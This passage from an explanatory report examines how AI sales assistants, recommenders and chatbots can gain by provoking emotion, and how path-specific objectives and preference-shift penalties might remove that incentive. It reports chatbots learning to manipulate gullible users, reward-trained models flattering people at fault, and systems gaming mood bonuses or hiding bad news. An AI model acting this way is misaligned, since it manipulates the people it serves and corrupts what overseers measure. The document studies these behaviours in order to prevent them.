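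Imai and colleagues suggest calculating how strongly an unmeasured trait would have to influence both arousal and purchases to change the conclusion. The estimate is more credible if only an implausibly strong influence could change it.

#### Ratings after the conversation

A mediator has to come before the outcome, but researchers often ask about feelings afterwards. In the companion-app experiment, for example, participants rated their anger from memory after they had left the chat. Someone who had written a sharp reply might have inferred from the reply that she had been angry, which would make anger look like a cause of replying.

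After a sale, a customer's report of her fear could be too high or too low. She may recall more fear than she felt, to justify the purchase. Or buying may relieve her fear, so that she reports less than someone who didn't buy.

### Varying the emotion separately

A better experiment changes the emotion independently of the message. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, apply this idea to an experiment by Brader and colleagues on news stories about immigration. Among people who read a negative story with a picture of a Latino man, about 60% were anxious and 82% opposed immigration, compared with 33% and 64% of the others. The experiment randomised the stories but not the anxiety, so it could not establish that anxiety caused the opposition.

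The proposed alternative splits participants into two groups. One group reads the stories as before. The other also reads them, but researchers randomly assign some of its members a writing task meant to change their anxiety, such as describing a frightening event in their lives. For the sales assistant, volunteers could do such a task, or a calming one, between reading the message and seeing the offer.

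For this design to work, the task must affect the choice only through the emotion, so it shouldn't mention burglary. It also must not calm anyone it is meant to frighten, which could happen because writing about a fear can relieve it. Even if both conditions hold, the results apply only to people whose emotions respond to the task, and the experiment may give a range for the indirect effect rather than a single number.

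#### Two experiments in a chain

One experiment could estimate how messages affect arousal, and another, such as Kircanski and colleagues' rigged game, could estimate how arousal affects purchases. Multiplying the two estimates can give a result with the wrong sign if these effects vary from person to person.

Suppose the alarming message arouses 80% of customers in one half of the population, and arousal makes those people 10 percentage points less likely to buy. The other half ignore the message, but would be 50 points more likely to buy if something else aroused them. On average, the message raises arousal by 40 points and arousal raises purchases by 20 points, so the analyst would multiply the two and predict a gain of 8 sales per hundred customers. The true indirect effect is a loss of 4, because the message arouses only people whom arousal makes less likely to buy.

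Showing each person both messages would reduce this problem, but a customer who reads about the burglar first may still be affected by it when reading the other message. Imai and colleagues point to an immigration survey that left about two weeks between its two versions and found little carry-over.

#### The same facts in different wording

Researchers can also turn the earlier comparison between neutral and emotive wording into an experiment, using several sets of facts about local burglary and assigning the versions at random. Participants should estimate the risk of burglary before they decide.

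If emotive wording raises fear and sales but not the risk estimates, the extra sales probably don't come from beliefs about risk. Fear would then be a good candidate for the cause, though the wording might also work by making the shop seem more caring. An experiment that varies both the wording and the emotion could test whether fear is responsible.

#### Measuring during the conversation

Arousal from a message can fade within minutes, so a single rating at the end may miss it. The researchers could instead ask for a quick rating after each message, before the customer's next choice. But the question may calm the customer or make her reconsider. To check, they could skip the question for a random group of customers and see whether that group buys at a different rate.

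Even frequent ratings may not separate the effects of the facts from those of the wording. A customer's fear and estimate of the risk can raise each other several times before the customer answers a question, so by then each depends partly on both the facts and the wording. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* explains that when effects extend over more than one time step, experiments generally can't isolate the part that follows a chosen path. The analyst then has to add assumptions or use a simulation.

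### Simulated users

In a simulation, an analyst can give the same customer both messages, set her emotions to any value and calculate the indirect effect exactly. The result applies to real customers only to the extent that the simulated customer responds as they would.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, built simulated users for testing recommender systems. Each user has three internal states between 0 and 1, one of which represents emotional satisfaction, $E$. After each item the user consumes, it changes according to

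$$E_{t+1} = E_t + 0.35\,(E^*_t - E_t),$$

where $E^*_t$ is a target that depends on how well the item suits the user, how pleasantly surprising it is and how popular it is with others. Each item therefore closes 35% of the gap between the user's satisfaction and the target. The other two states use the same rate of 0.35, which keeps the model simple but does not reflect any evidence that they change equally fast.

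In a comparison of 500 people with 500 simulated users, people clicked on 30.0% of recommendations and simulated users on 29.6%. But similar click rates do not show that the simulated emotions are accurate, since many different internal processes could produce the same behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe the model's formulas as computational choices and do not claim that its simulated states match measured human feelings. The model also has no variable for arousal, so it can't distinguish a frightened user from a dissatisfied one.

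#### Language models as stand-ins for people

Another option is to have language models play the customers. There is some evidence that they can predict how people usually react. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) found that GPT-4o's ratings often correlated with human participants' ratings at 0.9 or higher. But agreement was weaker for arousal, and the model's ratings varied much less than people's.

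This lack of variety matters because a system may benefit from manipulating a small minority of users. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to manipulate gullible users when they made up only 2% of the total. Simulated customers who all react like the average person would not reveal such behaviour.

Describing a particular person to the model may not restore the variety. Yang and colleagues gave language models personality profiles and tested them on 413 events to which people with different personalities reacted differently. The models chose the right emotion out of seven about a quarter of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The best result, from GPT-5.1, was 31%.

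Language models may also express too much emotion. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared models playing medical patients with people playing the same role. The people expressed fear in 2.6% of their responses, and the models did so in about 9.5%. The models also expressed more disgust and sadness. The people were acting too, so the comparison doesn't show how real patients would respond.

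The simulation could also misestimate how much emotion affects choices. *Outraged AI* (2025) matched 4,068 simulated participants to 1,017 real ones and reports that language models gave emotion more weight than cost when enforcing fairness. If simulated customers give emotion more weight than real ones do, the simulation would overestimate what the assistant gains by alarming people. Adding each participant's demographic and psychological profile made the models' behaviour more human, but the estimated effect of emotion could still be wrong.

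Simulated users are therefore more useful for choosing which messages to test than for estimating the size of an incentive. Before using them to estimate that size, researchers should run the same experiment on people and check both how the message changes emotion and how emotion changes the choice.

### When the assistant can read the measurements

Measuring arousal can also make the problem worse. If the assistant receives the readings, it can wait until the customer is already alarmed. In the earlier example, waiting sold more than sending the alarming message did.

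Systems that adapt to emotion already exist. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers on recommenders that consider users' attitudes, emotions or moods, and mentions higher purchase intent as a possible benefit. *You Are in Control of Your State* (Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee, 2026) argues that the way to influence what people do is to act on their state while they are deciding. The paper presents this as a way to help people control their own lives and tests no particular intervention, but a seller could try the same approach.

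A shop that wants to study its assistant should therefore measure emotion in a separate group of volunteers and keep the readings out of the assistant's inputs and training data.

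## Training a system that gains nothing from provoking emotion

Once an analyst knows that an assistant gains by alarming customers, the shop can change what it trains the assistant to maximise. Subtracting points for alarm would require the shop to decide how much alarm each set of facts warrants, and too high a penalty would reward the assistant for playing down real dangers. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest keeping the reward but not counting the part of it that comes through alarm.

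### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the environment *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is *subtle* if it is hard to write a reward for, perhaps because nobody can rank its values ethically or because we don't trust the designers to describe the ranking. It is *manipulable* if deliberately influencing it can easily do harm.

Alarm fits both parts of the definition. Nobody can say exactly how frightened each customer should be, and a seller who sets out to frighten people can easily harm them. The customer's understanding of the price is different, because the shop knows what it wants her to understand and can reward the assistant for explaining it. The designer has to sort every variable this way, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

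### Scoring a message without its effect on alarm

A *path-specific objective* is a training goal that counts only those effects of an action that avoid chosen variables. For the sales assistant, the designer would take three steps:

1. Choose a default action, here the plain message.
2. Predict how many customers would be alarmed after it, here 10 in 100.
3. Score every message as if it left exactly that many customers alarmed.

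If $\bar d$ is the default message and $A_{\bar d}$ is the alarm it would cause, the score of message $d$ is

$$\text{score}(d) = \mathbb{E}[U_{d,\,A_{\bar d}}].$$

The plain message scores 0.225 and the alarming one scores 0.175, so the assistant learns to use the plain wording. The shop gives up 12.5 sales per hundred customers.

The diagram that matches this score has no arrow from wording to alarm. The path test therefore shows no instrumental control incentive on alarm, even though wording still affects alarm in the world.

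The predicted alarm must not depend on what the assistant does, even indirectly. If the shop kept updating its figure of 10 in 100 by measuring the assistant's recent customers, the assistant could raise its future scores by alarming people now.

The choice of default can also change which message scores higher. In the earlier variation where alarmed readers of the alarming message buy half the time, that message scores 0.185 when the plain message is the default, still lower than the plain message. If the designer made the alarming message the default, it would score 0.43, higher than the plain message's 0.40.

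#### Combinations that never occur

The score depends on a prediction about customers who read the alarming text but are no more alarmed than readers of the plain one, and the shop may never have seen enough such customers to make that prediction. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows what can go wrong, using the example of a mobile game that picks an opponent for each new player. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace may come to overrate maces and buy one. To prevent this, the designers have the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

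But losing to an opponent with a mace also teaches her how to use one, so her ranking and her knowledge always change together. A predictor can fit the data equally well by attributing her purchase to either one. If it attributes the purchase to her knowledge, holding her ranking fixed makes no difference, and the system keeps choosing the opponent with the mace.

If every message that alarms customers also raises their estimate of the risk, a predictor could attribute the extra sales to the estimate and still give the alarming message a high score. Experiments that vary emotion separately from the message would help by supplying some of the missing combinations of emotion and risk estimate.

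### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a tiny invented world. An agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long route and 10 for the short route, but a person is standing on the short route beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10 points.

The researchers then treated the person's position as delicate and scored every action as if the person were still on the path. The short route now scored nothing, so the agent took the long one. In another version, the agent had a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short route because the path was now clear.

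Farquhar and colleagues think we often want an agent to adapt like this. Adapting to a person's emotions is more worrying, because an assistant trained this way would not gain by frightening a customer but could still gain by pressing its offer on someone a news story has just frightened.

Their other experiment used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on a recommendation became more likely to return, and users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but let the system gain from loyalty, since a recommender can fairly earn loyalty through good service. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst systems with copies of the best, and the path-specific objective changed how the procedure scored each system.

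Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted because these simulated users grew more interested in anything they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeatedly showing the same topics.

### Whether emotions are stable enough

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the protected state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. One example can show that a state is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a state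 is stable.

Emotions look much less stable than political beliefs. Almost any message about burglary will worry someone, whatever its author wanted. Suppose the assistant has a third message, which lists recent burglaries nearby and explains how the subscription would have stopped each one. It sells to 23% of calm readers and 48% of alarmed ones, and it alarms 60 in 100. With alarm held at the default level, its score is

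$$0.9 \times 0.23 + 0.1 \times 0.48 = 0.255,$$

which beats the plain message's 0.225. The assistant would send it and alarm 50 more customers in every hundred than the plain message does, without gaining anything in its score from their alarm. The shop would sell 38 subscriptions per hundred customers, more than with the original alarming message, so it would have little reason to object. If the facts don't warrant that much fear, the customers are no better off than if the assistant had an incentive to frighten them.

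Such side effects can also be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who is most interested in the content that would radicalise her. Similarly, the posts that best match a user's interest in politics may be the ones that make her angriest, and a feed that gained nothing from her anger would still show them.

#### Penalising the change itself

A designer who wants to limit side effects can penalise changes in the user directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on simulated users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. They compared this with a "natural" change, which they approximated as the change under a recommender that picks at random. The new recommender was penalised if its choices appealed much more to the users it had changed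 than they would have to users whose preferences had changed naturally. In their simulations, a recommender trained with this penalty avoided the manipulative behaviour that ordinary training produced and still kept users engaged.

A shop could similarly penalise the system for any alarm beyond what the plain message causes. This would discourage the message listing burglaries, which the path-specific objective favours. But it would also discourage a frightening message that people need, and it would again give the system an incentive to influence alarm, this time by keeping customers calm.

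#### Shortening the horizon

Another option is to train the system only on immediate rewards. As with *MONA*, the system could still gain by provoking a feeling that immediately raises its reward.

A short planning horizon can make things worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A recommender that maximises only the next click always shows it, while one that plans further ahead does not. A companion app that begs users to stay may be similar, since begging prolonged conversations but made people more inclined to quit. However, a longer horizon also gives a system time to learn slower kinds of influence.

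### Choosing a baseline for a state that fades

The path-specific objective requires a prediction of the protected state, and Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to make that prediction. In their simulation, all three reduced drift by similar amounts. They may differ more when the protected state is alarm, which can fade within minutes.

Suppose a news story has alarmed 40 in 100 customers just before they reach the shop's website, and another 10 are alarmed for other reasons. If the effect of the story halves every 20 minutes, 15 in 100 will be alarmed an hour later. The table assumes that the plain message does not add to the alarm.

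| Baseline | How the designer predicts alarm | Predicted to be alarmed after an hour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | Simulates customers under a policy the designer trusts, such as always sending the plain message | 15 in 100 | Needs a realistic simulation of customers |
| Natural evolution | Applies a rule for how alarm changes over time | 15 in 100 | Leaves out alarm that even a plain message would cause |
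| Frozen state | Records alarm at the start and assumes it stays the same | 50 in 100 | Becomes wrong as soon as alarm fades |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the default policy the most principled baseline, and it also works best for emotion. A bank's plain alert about a theft frightens people for good reason, and that fear counts as normal only under this baseline.

However, the more accurate baselines reward the assistant for rushing customers whom the story has frightened, because they correctly predict that the plain message would sell to 32.5 in 100 customers at once but only 23.75 in 100 after an hour. With the frozen baseline, the score is 0.325 at both times, so the assistant gains nothing by hurrying. A designer who uses a more accurate baseline would therefore need another safeguard, such as a compulsory wait before any purchase.

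Freezing the state causes problems over a longer session. Predicting clicks from a user's original preferences relies on a frozen baseline, and Carroll and colleagues warn that objectives like this can lock people into those preferences. They describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them when it learned his preferences, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Something similar could happen within an evening to a person who is angry when she opens a news feed. If the feed treats her as angry throughout, it will keep choosing posts for an angry reader, and those posts may keep her angry. Recording her mood again later won't help if she is still angry.

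### Rewarding good feelings instead

Some designers take the opposite approach and deliberately reward a system for improving how people feel, which gives it an incentive to steer their emotions. Whether this helps people depends on which feelings the designer counts as good and how the system detects them.

*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes a video recommender that normally maximises engagement. After a user has had three or more days of mostly negative or neutral moods, it switches to a policy that is also rewarded when the user's mood improves from negative to neutral or positive. In a simulation of 1,000 users over 30 days, the recommender cut the average number of days in a negative mood from 5.22 to 2.14, while engagement fell by only 2.25%.

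The bonus itself may have done little. When the researchers removed it and kept the rest of the policy, negative days rose only from 14.98 to 15.45, and recovery time fell slightly, from 7.82 days to 7.74. The two comparisons evidently count negative days differently, since the full system has 2.14 in one and 14.98 in the other.

The definition of happiness is a deeper problem. Jain and colleagues inferred moods from simulated users' behavior, and labelled a group "happy" because its members interacted a lot and watched consistently. A system that earns a bonus for making users happy is therefore partly rewarded for making them use the platform more. The bonus also rewards improvement rather than a steady good mood, and there is no penalty when a mood worsens. A system could therefore earn the bonus repeatedly by letting a user's mood fall and then restoring it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge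 the risk of unintended emotional manipulation.

*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a simpler reward, which gives a reply +1 if the simulated user's next emotion is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. Under that rule, a bank's assistant would lose a point for telling a customer about a theft and could avoid the penalty by hiding the theft. *EIBench* (2026) tracks changes in a simulated user's anger and trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the assistant deserves it.

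#### What a chatbot learned from an emotion score

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on conversations with simulated users, each with a mood score from 0 to 100. The user's score at the end of the conversation was the model's reward. The model's result on a test with similar simulated users rose from 13.3 to 79.2.

About a quarter of those training users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. To find out what the model learned from them, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (*Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, 2026) repeated the training with such users making up between 0% and 50% of the total. They then showed the models 1,000 posts about personal conflicts. An online community had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

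The original model told 34% of the people at fault that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left that figure about the same, but it rose by three or four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of such users in training. The trained models distinguished who was at fault as well as before, but they sided with everyone more often, including people who asked them to be honest. The increase was 11 points for those people and 13 for people who made no such request, a difference too small to show that asking had helped.

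Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to manipulate only the users who reward it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model usually couldn't tell which users wanted validation, so it gave everyone more. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly gave the extra validation to users who wanted it.

Replacing the mood score with a general rating of the conversation did not solve the problem. The gap between models trained with 50% validation-seeking users and models trained with none fell only from 17 points to 13. The AI judge could read the users' replies, so it probably gave higher ratings to conversations that had pleased them. The users were simulated and most of the tests used one small model, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown.

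#### When changing emotion is the purpose

A path-specific objective that protects emotion would be useless for a therapy chatbot, whose job is to change how people feel. For such cases, Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would consider it at least as good as having no system. Someone in a panic would probably want help calming down, both at the time and afterward. Someone angry about an injustice might object to a chatbot soothing her, even if she would later be glad it did. The rule would then forbid the soothing, and Carroll and colleagues concede that in many situations it permits only inaction.
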